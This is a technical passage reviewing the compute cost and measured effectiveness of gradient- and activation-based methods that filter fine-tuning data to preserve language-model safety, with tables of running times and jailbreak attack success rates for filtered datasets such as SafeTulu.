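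Faster compression soon stops helping much, because the forward and backward passes and saving the results take most of the time. Hu and colleagues timed LoGra and their own method, FactGraSS, on Llama-3.1-8B with one H200 GPU, keeping 1,024 numbers per layer. FactGraSS compressed 72,684 tokens per second and LoGra 27,255, but for the whole job the rates were 8,594 and 7,478, a gain of only 15%. Compression took 14 of FactGraSS's 116 microseconds per token and 37 of LoGra's 134. The rest of the work takes about 100 microseconds with either method, so even instant compression would give only about 10,000 tokens per second.

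Keeping more numbers per layer hardly affected the speed, but it increases storage. FactGraSS handled 8,584 tokens per second with 256 numbers per layer and 8,681 with 4,096. The features for the one billion tokens in this test take up 112 GB at the smaller size and 1.8 TB at the larger, if they cover all 224 linear layers in the model's blocks at 2 bytes per number.

Once compression is fast, the forward and backward passes take the largest share of the compute. Scoring only the top four of 32 blocks leaves 1.25F, 80% of which is the forward pass. Only shorter texts, fewer checkpoints or a smaller model can reduce the forward-pass compute further. Using one checkpoint instead of LESS's four would cut the time from about 48 hours to 12. Xia and colleagues found that data selected with one checkpoint gave an average score of 47.8 on their three benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for four checkpoints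 and 46.0 for random data. Dropping three checkpoints therefore loses a little under half of the gain over random data.

Comparing candidates with unsafe references takes almost no compute once the features are small. Reddy and colleagues had 939,343 candidates and 43,469 unsafe references, or 41 billion pairs. With rank-1 factors for 28 layers, each pair takes about 1,800 multiplications, so comparing every pair would need about as much arithmetic as computing the gradients of seven 500-token examples on a 7-billion-weight model.

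### Published running times

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest set of timings on one dataset. It compares its method, LARF, with He and colleagues' gradient score, GradSafe and SEAL on Alpaca. LARF compares hidden states from a single layer and computes no gradients. GradSafe computes gradients only for weights it identifies as critical to safety. SEAL (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a selector that learns which examples conflict with a set of safe ones.

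The table compares these timings with those for the gradient shortcuts. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. The running times for LoGra and FactGraSS are calculated from their throughput.

| Method | Source | Scoring model | Data | Time and hardware | GPU-hours | Examples per GPU-second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS, four checkpoints | Xia and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2-7B | 270,000 instructions | 48 h, one A100 | 48 | 1.6 |
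| LoGra | Hu and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 billion tokens of web text | 37 h, one H200 | 37 | 7.3 |
| FactGraSS | Hu and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 billion tokens of web text | 32 h, one H200 | 32 | 8.4 |
| SimpleLoRIF | Reddy and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-0.6B | Tulu 3, 939,343 examples | 61 min, eight H100s | 8.1 | 32 |
| Target model's gradients | Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Llama3.2-3B | Dolly, about 15,000 examples | 90 min, one GH200 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
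| Off-the-shelf proxy | Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Llama3.2-1B | Dolly | 40 min, one GH200 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| IProX, with proxy construction | Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 1.3B to 2.5B proxies | Dolly | 43–51 min, one GH200 | 0.7–0.9 | 4.9–5.8 |
| He and colleagues' score | Li, Li and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca, 52,000 examples | 3 h, four A100s | 12 | 1.2 |
| GradSafe | Li, Li and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 5.3 h, one A100 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
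| SEAL | Li, Li and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 6 h, eight A100s | 48 | 0.3 |
| LARF | Li, Li and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 0.5 h, one A100 | 0.5 | 29 |

These rows are not directly comparable. The A100 is an older and slower processor than the others, and the texts differ in length. The web text came in blocks of 1,024 tokens, while He and colleagues' score uses only the first ten tokens of each response. The timings also cover different steps. The LESS figure leaves out the warm-up, which Xia and colleagues call the second most compute-intensive step, and the SimpleLoRIF figure leaves out the references. Chen and colleagues list no time for warming up the target model and skip projection. Li, Li and colleagues leave projection out of the time for He and colleagues' score because projection time depends on the method used. They were also timing competitors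 to their own method, and may not have tuned the competitors' code as carefully.

Comparisons within one study are safer, and they show that running time does not closely follow the number of arithmetic operations. LARF used 24 times fewer GPU-hours than He and colleagues' score. Based on operation counts alone, the gap should be three- to seven-fold, since LARF needs only a forward pass, or less than half of one if it stops at the layer it reads. The rest of the gap probably comes from computing and handling full-size gradients one at a time for He and colleagues' score.

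The IProX timings are consistent with this. Scoring took 38 to 44 minutes for proxies of 1.3 to 2.5 billion weights, so nearly doubling the proxy's size added at most six minutes. Including the 5 to 7 minutes needed to build the proxy, IProX saved 43% to 52% of the time the full model took, slightly less than the "more than half" that Chen and colleagues claim.

### Screening Tulu 3 with an 8B model

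SimpleLoRIF took 61 minutes on eight H100s, or about 8 GPU-hours, with a scoring model of only 0.6 billion weights. If time grows in proportion to the number of weights, screening the same data with an 8-billion-weight target model's own gradients would take about 13 times as long, or about 108 GPU-hours.

Measured throughput suggests that this figure is far too high. Reddy and colleagues fine-tuned for 2,297 steps on batches of 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 602 million tokens in total. If this run covered Tulu 3 once with little padding, the average example has about 640 tokens. At the speed Hu and colleagues measured for FactGraSS on Llama-3.1-8B, a full backward pass over all the data would take 19 GPU-hours, and scoring only the top four blocks would take 8 to 10 GPU-hours.

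On these assumptions, each processor in the SimpleLoRIF run did about a tenth as much arithmetic per second as the one in Hu and colleagues' test. With a small model, a fast processor probably sits idle while the program loads text, starts operations and saves results. If so, a tiny proxy saves much less time than you would expect from its size, unless the developer also removes those delays.

The same throughput gives rough figures for two alternatives, one epoch of fine-tuning and scoring with an LLM judge. Fine-tuning needs the full forward and backward passes. The judge reads each example with a scoring rubric and writes a rating, which takes no backward pass. Reddy and colleagues compared their filter with an 8B judge whose rubric is roughly 800 tokens long. The table assumes that the judge's output, a score and a brief reason, takes 25 tokens.

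| Job on 602 million tokens | Basis | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring with a 0.6B model, top four blocks | Measured | 8 |
| Scoring with an 8B model, top four blocks | Time grows with number of weights | 108 |
| Scoring with an 8B model, top four blocks | FactGraSS throughput | 8–10 |
| Scoring with an 8B model, all blocks | FactGraSS throughput | 19 |
| One epoch of fine-tuning an 8B model | FactGraSS throughput | 17–26 |
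| 8B judge, rubric processed once and reused | FactGraSS throughput | 6–9 |
| 8B judge, rubric processed for every example | FactGraSS throughput | 13–20 |

The ranges depend on how much of the backward pass the FactGraSS software skips. The judge figures are probably too low, because a model generates output one token at a time, which is slower than processing input. Variable-length texts would also slow every job estimated from the FactGraSS figure, which was measured on equal-length blocks.

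Gradient scoring and an LLM judge therefore need similar compute on models of the same size, so the choice between them should depend on which filters better. Removing a fifth of the data also shortens every later epoch by a fifth. On the 8B model this saves 3 to 5 GPU-hours per epoch, which offsets the 8 GPU-hours of scoring after about two epochs.

Choosing how much data to remove can take far more compute than scoring it. Reddy and colleagues tested four removal fractions for each of two filters, plus the unfiltered data, with three seeds each. This required 27 fine-tuning runs of a model with about 1.2 billion weights. Each run needs about five times the arithmetic of the scoring pass, so the whole test took roughly a hundred times as much compute as scoring.

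### What a developer can reuse

Once features are stored, trying a new reference set requires only computing the new references' gradients and quickly comparing them with those features. At SimpleLoRIF's speed, 1,000 new references take about half a minute on one processor. Xia and colleagues reused one set of features to select data for all three of their benchmarks.

Reddy and colleagues suggest scoring the same stored features against sycophantic responses to find which parts of a dataset most encourage flattery. A judge would need a new rubric and another pass over all the data to do this. SimpleLoRIF's features take about 3.6 KB per example, which is small enough to store routinely, and their size does not grow with the scoring model.

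Stored scores are useful too, although they are tied to one reference set. A developer can change the removal fraction or filter only parts of the dataset without computing new gradients. Reddy and colleagues released a tool that does this for Tulu 3, and they note that anyone whose dataset shares sources with Tulu 3 can look up the overlapping examples. The lookup works because an example's features depend only on its text, the scoring model and the random matrices. LESS features also depend on the warm-up data, so the same example has different features in two datasets that each had their own warm-up.

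Features and scores computed with one scoring model don't carry over to another. Retraining a model also changes its gradients, sometimes drastically, as the insecure-code test on Mistral showed. A developer who scores with the target's own gradients should therefore recompute the features after each update to the target, or at least check whether the ranking has changed. At SimpleLoRIF's speed, rescoring a sample of 5,000 examples takes under three minutes on one processor. A proxy model can stay fixed while the target changes, which keeps the stored features usable, but the developer has to check after each change that the proxy's ranking still predicts damage to the target.

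### Screening many customer uploads

Shen and colleagues say a main use for safety screening is at companies that let customers fine-tune closed models on their own data. Such a provider has fixed models and many small, unfamiliar datasets, so the one-off computation matters more than it does for a single large dataset.

Screening takes the least compute when the scoring model and the references are fixed. The provider then computes the references' average gradient once for each model version and compares every upload with it. Examples from different customers can share a batch. At SimpleLoRIF's speed, an upload of 10,000 examples takes about five minutes on one processor. Scoring with the top four of the target model's 32 blocks takes 1.25F per example. Three epochs of full fine-tuning take 9F, so screening adds about 14% to the job's compute. It adds about a fifth for adapter training,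 which needs less compute per epoch.

Methods that need training on each upload fit this setting poorly. SEAL's selector has one trainable number per example, so it cannot score a new upload without more training. Shen and colleagues describe the training as a one-time effort, but that holds only for repeated fine-tuning on the same dataset. They also show that the selector can be trained with a smaller model, which would reduce the compute per upload but not eliminate it.

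A proxy built separately for each upload has a similar problem. On Dolly, IProX saved about 46 to 52 minutes of scoring and took 5 to 7 minutes to build. If building time stays the same for smaller datasets, the proxy takes longer to build than it saves on uploads of fewer than about 2,000 examples. A provider could instead build one proxy from its own data for all customers, but Chen and colleagues built theirs from the data they were selecting from, so it is unknown how well a shared proxy would rank new uploads.

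Computation that depends only on the model is easier to spread across uploads, because a provider does it once per model version. To find the layer that LARF reads, Li, Li and colleagues strengthened and weakened each of 21 layers by two amounts and counted how often the model refused a set of prompts. This takes 84 rounds of generating answers, but every later upload needs only a forward pass.

A provider can also score all the data with a proxy first, then rescore only the riskiest examples on the target model. With a 0.6B proxy, an 8B target and two fifths of the examples rescored, this takes about 48% of the compute needed to score everything on the target. The saving is largest when most uploads are harmless and the provider rescores only those with many high-scoring examples. That requires a fixed score threshold, because a rule that always removes the top fifth of examples would also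 remove a fifth of a safe upload.

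## Whether filtering with approximate scores makes fine-tuned models safer

Approximate scores are worth computing only if models trained on the filtered data are safer. The argument for screening with them has three premises, and each needs its own test. Comparing approximate and full scores tests whether the approximate ranking is close enough. Fine-tuning on only the top-ranked examples tests whether they cause the loss of safety. Fine-tuning on everything else tests whether removing them leaves a safer model. If removal works with an approximate ranking, closeness to full scoring matters less, although more accurate gradients might have made the model safer still.

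### SafeTulu against its baselines

Reddy and colleagues ran the largest removal test. They created SafeTulu by removing about 188,000 of Tulu 3's 939,343 examples, the fifth whose gradients align most closely with those of unsafe responses. They scored the data on Qwen3-0.6B with SimpleLoRIF, which keeps heavily compressed gradients from the top four blocks. They grouped 43,469 unsafe references from SafeRLHF into clusters and compared each candidate with the nearest cluster's average, without comparing it with safe references.

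They then fine-tuned four larger models with three seeds each and measured ASR on harmful requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench under two jailbreak attacks, the single-turn GCG and the multi-turn ActorBreaker. The baselines were unfiltered Tulu 3 and three versions that also had a fifth of the data removed, either at random, by the ratings of an LLM judge (Qwen3-8B), or by He and colleagues' two-sided gradient score. The table gives the average ASR (%).

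| Attack and model | Unfiltered | Random removal | LLM judge | Two-sided score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| GCG, Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| GCG, Olmo-2-1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| GCG, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |
| ActorBreaker, Qwen3-1.7B | 43.0 | 41.7 | 39.7 | 42.0 | 36.3 |
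| ActorBreaker, Llama-3.2-1B | 42.7 | 43.3 | 41.7 | 43.3 | 39.7 |
| ActorBreaker, Olmo-2-1B | 47.0 | 46.0 | 45.7 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| ActorBreaker, Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 43.7 | 43.3 | 41.3 | 37.7 |

SafeTulu had the lowest ASR in every row. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative. ASR fell from 47.7% to 37.0%, which is 10.7 points, or 22% of the starting value. The relative reduction was 20% for Llama-3.2-1B, 14% for Olmo and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, where ASR fell by only 4.7 points because GCG seldom succeeded in the first place.

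Random removal is the stricter comparison because it also shrinks the dataset. SafeTulu lowered GCG's success rate by 15.0, 9.7, 6.7 and 2.7 points more than random removal did on the four models, and each difference was at least 2.5 times its standard error. Under ActorBreaker, the additional reductions were 2.7 to 6.0 points, each only about twice its standard error, but they appeared on all four models. The standard errors reflect variation between training seeds but not the choice of harmful requests. Reddy and colleagues also don't report ASR for plain requests without an attack, which most other studies of filtering measure.

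Filtering barely reduced capability. On six tests of knowledge, maths, code and instruction following, no model trained on SafeTulu scored more than about one point below its unfiltered counterpart. The apparent gains on Qwen are weak evidence that filtering improves capability. Its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, rose from 37.2% to 46.1%, but random removal gave 45.2%, and the unfiltered runs varied widely between seeds. SafeTulu models refused harmless requests about as often as the others did, so they didn't become safer by refusing everything.

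### How much to remove

Reddy and colleagues varied the share of data removed for Llama-3.2-1B and measured ASR (%) under GCG.

| Share removed | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 38.0 | 36.3 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Gradient filter | 38.0 | 35.0 | 33.7 | 30.3 | 39.0 |

ASR fell as the gradient filter removed up to 20% of the data, but at 40% it was above the unfiltered level. Reddy and colleagues infer that the filter had by then removed all the harmful data and begun to remove examples that support safety. Having less data may also have contributed, since randomly removing 20% raised ASR by 2 points on this model, and they ran no random control at 40%. The best fraction to remove could be quite different for another dataset or model.

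The judge did best at 10%, so the main comparison at 20% overstates the gradient filter's advantage. With each method at its best fraction, the gap is 4.7 points instead of 8.7. At 5% and 10%, the two methods differ by 1.3 points, which is less than the standard error.

The judge's removal rates suggest why it got worse. It rates each example from 0 to 5, and Reddy and colleagues break ties at random. At the 20% cut, it removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven unrelated parts of Tulu 3, including maths, code and table questions. Random removal would produce rates this uniform. If nearly every example in those parts scored 0, then only about 5% of Tulu 3 scored higher, and random draws filled the rest of the quota. That would make the judge's 20% cut mostly random, and its ASR of 39.0% is indeed close to the 40.0% for random removal. On this evidence, gradients were no better than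 a judge at finding the worst few percent, but they could still rank examples that the judge scored the same.

### What the gradient filter removed

The gradient filter's removal rates varied much more. It removed 7.9% of NuminaMath, a set of competition problems, and 19.4% of a set of grade-school problems. Within NuminaMath, it removed examples containing a Python error message 1.71 times as often as the subset's average. It also tended to remove simple requests to write a Python function, and it removed arithmetic story problems more often than problems set up with algebra. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce immediate compliance, but they call these patterns only suggestive because they did not retrain without each type of example.

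The filter removed 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix, parts of Tulu 3 that train models to handle harmful requests. This looks like a mistake, since some of the removed examples are refusals. A one-sided score would be prone to this error because a refusal shares its subject and much of its wording with the unsafe references. SafeTulu was still safer, so either losing these examples mattered little or a filter that kept them would have done better.

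A two-sided score should avoid the error, but in this test it did no better than random removal on Olmo and hardly better on Llama-3.1-8B. Reddy and colleagues built the score's safe side from SafeRLHF's safe responses, which aren't necessarily refusals, whereas He and colleagues used refusals. SafeTulu also compares candidates with clusters instead of one average. Because of these differences, the result doesn't show that the safe side is useless.

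### Whether the top-ranked examples do the damage

Two groups tested the second premise by fine-tuning on only the top or bottom of a ranking, and both compared gradients with activations. LARF, from Li, Li and colleagues, scores each example using its hidden state at one middle layer. The score is that state's similarity to 100 harmful answers minus its similarity to 100 refusals of the same requests. Their gradient baseline is He and colleagues' two-sided score. The table gives ASR (%) on DirectHarm4 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples.

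| Model and dataset | Random | LARF, top | LARF, bottom | Gradients, top | Gradients, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, Alpaca | 25.0 | 52.0 | 0.8 | 49.0 | 4.3 |
| Llama3-8B, Dolly | 55.3 | 79.3 | 7.5 | 74.5 | 37.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Alpaca | 22.5 | 49.5 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Dolly | 54.0 | 84.0 | 3.8 | 67.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 27.5 | 44.5 | 0.3 | 44.5 | 7.8 |
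| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 50.5 | 83.8 | 9.5 | 60.5 | 20.3 |

Both methods found damaging examples except in one case. On Llama3.1-8B with Alpaca, the examples that gradients ranked highest did less harm than a random draw. LARF's lowest-ranked examples were safer than the gradient method's in every row.

The gradient score's bottom lists were also safer than random in all six rows. This conflicts with *DataShield*, where the bottom lists from Dolly were worse than random for every model. Much of the conflict comes from the random draws. On Dolly, random examples gave an ASR of 50.5% to 55.3% in LARF's tests but 21.5% to 37.0% in *DataShield*'s, although both groups averaged three draws and trained rank-8 adapters for three epochs at the same learning rate. This 18- to 33-point gap between nearly identical controls is as large as many of the effects the two groups report, so the claim that gradients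 pick unsafe Dolly data at the bottom is weaker than either study alone would suggest.

A baseline in *DataShield* weakens another common claim, that content classifiers cannot detect this kind of data. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, ranked Alpaca and Dolly examples by how unsafe they looked. Its top 1,000 did more damage than the gradient score's in four of the six settings. Its bottom 1,000 were less safe than the gradient score's in five of six. The classifier could find risky examples, some of which are mildly harmful (one Dolly question is about how to fake illness to skip school), but was worse than the gradient score at recognising safe ones. The SafeTulu judge similarly matched gradients only when a small fraction of the data was removed.

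These tests give no reliable figures for SEAL. LARF's tables give identical figures for its top and bottom lists in all 18 comparisons, which is almost certainly an error. *DataShield* repeats nearly all of those figures.

Data attribution can also target data that is itself objectionable. Yijun Pan and colleagues built DABUF, which Li, Li and colleagues describe as a filter that removes jailbreaking and biased examples from training data. Success on that task would not show that a method can find damaging examples that look harmless.

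### Removing the top fifth

Training a model on 1,000 risky examples alone shows that they can damage it, but not that a model trained on the rest of the dataset will be safe. To test that, *DataShield* samples 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, removes the 20% that each method scores as riskiest and fine-tunes on the remainder. The table gives ASR (%) on DirectHarm4.

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Unfiltered | Gradients | SEAL | LARF | *DataShield* |
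|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.0 | 61.8 | 52.0 | 42.5 | 39.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 53.8 | 50.3 | 47.0 |
| Llama3-8B, Alpaca | 12.8 | 23.8 | 17.8 | 16.3 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.5 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 43.8 | 34.8 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 9.5 | 78.5 | 56.5 | 55.3 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

The table leaves out Llama3-8B on Dolly because the gradient filter's figures in that setting match those for unfiltered Qwen2.5-7B on all three benchmarks, presumably through a copying error. In the other five settings, ASR fell by an average of 10 points with the gradient filter, 19 with SEAL, 23 with LARF and 27 with *DataShield*'s own filter.

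No filter came close to preserving the original model's safety on Dolly. The best one left Llama3.1-8B at 47.0%, up from 11.0% before fine-tuning, so the four fifths of the data that it rated less risky still caused about half of the damage. This fits the finding that benign data gradually moves a model toward unsafe weights. Li, Li and colleagues accept that filtering alone cannot fully prevent the damage and suggest combining it with training methods that protect safety.

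Unlike the *DataShield* comparison, LARF's includes a random-removal control, and it shows much smaller effects. Li, Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples each of code, medical questions and maths, removed 2,000 from each set by each method, and fine-tuned three models on the remaining data. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to DirectHarm4. Average ASR over each method's nine runs was 22.8% with either random removal or the gradient filter, 23.0% with SEAL and 20.1% with LARF. The gradient filter helped all three models on code, made little difference on maths and made safety worse for two of the three models on medical data. On Llama3.1-8B, removing the medical examples the filter ranked riskiest raised ASR from 11.0% to 20.5%.

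LARF beat random removal in eight of the nine runs and tied in the other, but four of the eight gains were under one point, which is less than the sampling error of about two points from DirectHarm4's 400 requests. Among larger models fine-tuned on the medical data, LARF lowered ASR by 6 points for Qwen2.5-72B but by less than one point for a 32B Qwen and a 70B Llama.

### Long answers or direct answers

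Response length may explain part of the activation-based filters' success. On Llama3-8B, the 1,000 Dolly examples that LARF ranks riskiest have responses averaging 320 tokens, against 75 for the whole dataset. These examples are under 7% of Dolly but contain about 28% of its response tokens. Filtering them out therefore removes far more training text than filtering out 1,000 random examples, and training on less text may in itself reduce drift. Neither study includes a control that removes the longest responses or a random set with the same number of tokens.

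By contrast, in six of Tulu 3's eleven largest parts, the examples SafeTulu's filter removed were at least 20% shorter than those it kept. They were longer in only two. So an activation filter that removes long lists and a gradient filter that removes mostly short, direct answers both produced safer models. The filters may catch different kinds of damage, since one group tested its models on plain requests and the other on attacks, or each filter may suit its own dataset. Nobody appears to have run both filters on the same data and trained on what each one kept, which would show whether they find the same harm.

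### Whether compression explains the weak gradient baselines

Gradient filters did worse than activation filters in both comparisons, and compression may be one reason. Li, Li and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on the first ten response tokens with respect to all the model's weights, then compressed it with a projector whose size they do not give. *DataShield* describes the same ten-token gradient but doesn't mention compression. Reddy and colleagues do not state how they stored the gradients for their two-sided baseline.

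Compression is unlikely to be the main cause. Scores projected to 8,192 numbers have an estimated correlation of about 0.95 with exact ones, based on He and colleagues' similarities, so only a much smaller projection could do serious harm. Projection noise should also blur every ranking to a similar degree, but in LARF's tests the gradient score's bottom lists were nearly as safe as LARF's on Alpaca and far less safe on Dolly.

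Truncation explains that pattern better. Ten tokens are about 3% of a 320-token response, and Dolly's riskiest responses are unusually long for the dataset. The references may also have hurt the gradient baseline. Li, Li and colleagues gave it the same references as LARF, covering 20 categories of harm, and their average may be noisier than that of He and colleagues' single category.

SafeTulu is also evidence against compression as the explanation. Its features are rank-1 factors from four blocks of a model with 0.6 billion weights, one of the most aggressive combinations of shortcuts in use. It still beat a gradient baseline, and it scored whole responses. Rerunning LARF's gradient baseline with uncompressed gradients, and separately with full responses, would show which factor matters.

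### Filtering by gradient size alone

Bach and colleagues (April 2026) filter on the size of each gradient, which removes the need for references. They tested the filter while training Qwen3-4B on four tasks in sequence. The final ASR was 16.6% for their baseline and 11.8% for random selection. The table shows the results when the filter kept different shares of each batch.

| Share of batch kept | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
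|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR (%) | 2.7 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Average task score (%) | 59.3 | 58.1 | 57.1 | 57.2 |

The results in the 60% column suggest that most of the benefit comes from the method's loss filter, which takes less compute than gradients. About 68% of the batch passes that filter, so keeping 60% means keeping nearly nine in ten of the examples that pass, and the gradient step removes few of them. ASR was still well below that of random selection. If the result holds on other models, a forward pass alone could provide much of the protection. Bach and colleagues describe the 10% setting as trading a little task performance for safety, but in their results it does best on both.

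At its default setting, the method trains on only a fifth of each batch, rather than removing a suspicious fifth, so fewer examples contribute to each update. A developer who needs the model to learn from the whole dataset cannot use this setting.

### What better gradients buy

If approximate gradients work, more accurate ones might work better. Nayak and colleagues (February 2026) studied a related question, although they measured task accuracy, not safety. They separated two choices that earlier methods had combined: how to represent each example, and how to select examples once the similarities are known.

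Nayak and colleagues compared LESS's gradient features with two other representations, a weighted average of the model's hidden states and embeddings from a small off-the-shelf text encoder. Using the same selection rule for all three, they picked 500 to 10,000 examples and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each selection. Gradient features gave the lowest loss on the reference examples for all five target tasks and the best accuracy on three. Hidden states were best on grade-school maths, and random selection was competitive on coding. On a newer pool of data, hidden states and text embeddings matched or beat gradients on accuracy.

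In another test, training on the 500 examples whose text embeddings were closest to the target task gave better accuracy on four of five tasks than training on the 500 closest by gradients, despite a much higher reference loss. The gradient features took more compute and gave a better fit to the references, but this only sometimes led to better behaviour. The same problem applies to safety screens, which also score examples by their effect on reference loss.

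The selection rule affected results even when the features stayed the same. LESS's original rule, which ranks candidates by their highest similarity to any reference, consistently did worse than the alternatives, perhaps because it favours candidates close to only a few references. Taking the best match for each reference in turn worked best for small selections, while methods that spread the selection across the references did better for large ones. SafeTulu's score resembles LESS's rule, since it scores each candidate by its similarity to the nearest cluster. Removing the top matches for each cluster in turn would be an easy variation to test, because changing the rule takes almost no compute once the features exist.

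Nayak and colleagues also derive a bound on the loss of a model trained on a selected subset. Apart from training error and terms for sample size and for how well any one model can fit all the data, the bound is the sum of two distances:

distance(subset, references) + distance(references, target task).

The selection affects only the distance between the subset and the references. Even perfectly accurate gradients cannot reduce the distance between the references and the behaviour the developer cares about. The theorem assumes a simplified loss that does not describe language models exactly, and it covers choosing which data to keep, not which to drop. Still, it fits the drop in ASR that He and colleagues saw when they changed the topic of their references.

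The advantage of selection over random sampling also shrank as the selection grew. A safety filter that keeps 80% of the data is at the large end of that range, where the choice of features mattered least. Nayak and colleagues found that models with only 135 million weights could select useful data for larger ones, which also suggests that moderate errors in the ranking are tolerable. A developer with a fixed budget would probably improve safety more by using a wider set of references and a few extra fine-tuning runs to choose the removal fraction than by replacing good approximate gradients with exact ones. That inference comes from accuracy tests, and harmful behaviour may respond differently.

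### No direct comparison with full gradients

None of these studies compares a cheap gradient filter with an uncompressed, full-gradient filter on the same target model and measures safety.

| Study | Filter tested | Gradient comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Compressed gradients from a 0.6B proxy | Two-sided score, compression not stated | ASR under attack |
| Li, Li and colleagues | Activations from one layer | All weights, ten tokens, then projection | ASR on plain requests |
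| *DataShield* | Activations from one layer | Ten tokens, compression not stated | ASR on plain requests |
| Bach and colleagues | Gradient size, no references | None | ASR and task score |
| Nayak and colleagues | Projected adapter gradients | None | Reference loss and accuracy |

IProX comes closest to a direct test because Chen and colleagues compared selection by proxies with selection by the target's own gradients, but they measured only task accuracy. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether approximate rankings are close enough to full ones for safety filtering. SafeTulu shows that one low-compute filter helps, but not how much of the possible gain it captured.

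The experiment is feasible on the models Reddy and colleagues used. With a fixed reference set, exact scoring on a one-billion-weight target takes about four forward passes per example and stores no gradients. A developer could remove the top fifth of examples by exact scores, by SimpleLoRIF scores from the same target and by SimpleLoRIF scores from the 0.6B proxy, then fine-tune on each remaining set and on one with a random fifth removed. Detecting a small difference would take most of the compute. In Reddy and colleagues' runs, ASR typically varied by about 2.6 points between seeds, so detecting a two-point difference between two filters at two standard errors would take about 14 seeds per filter instead of three.
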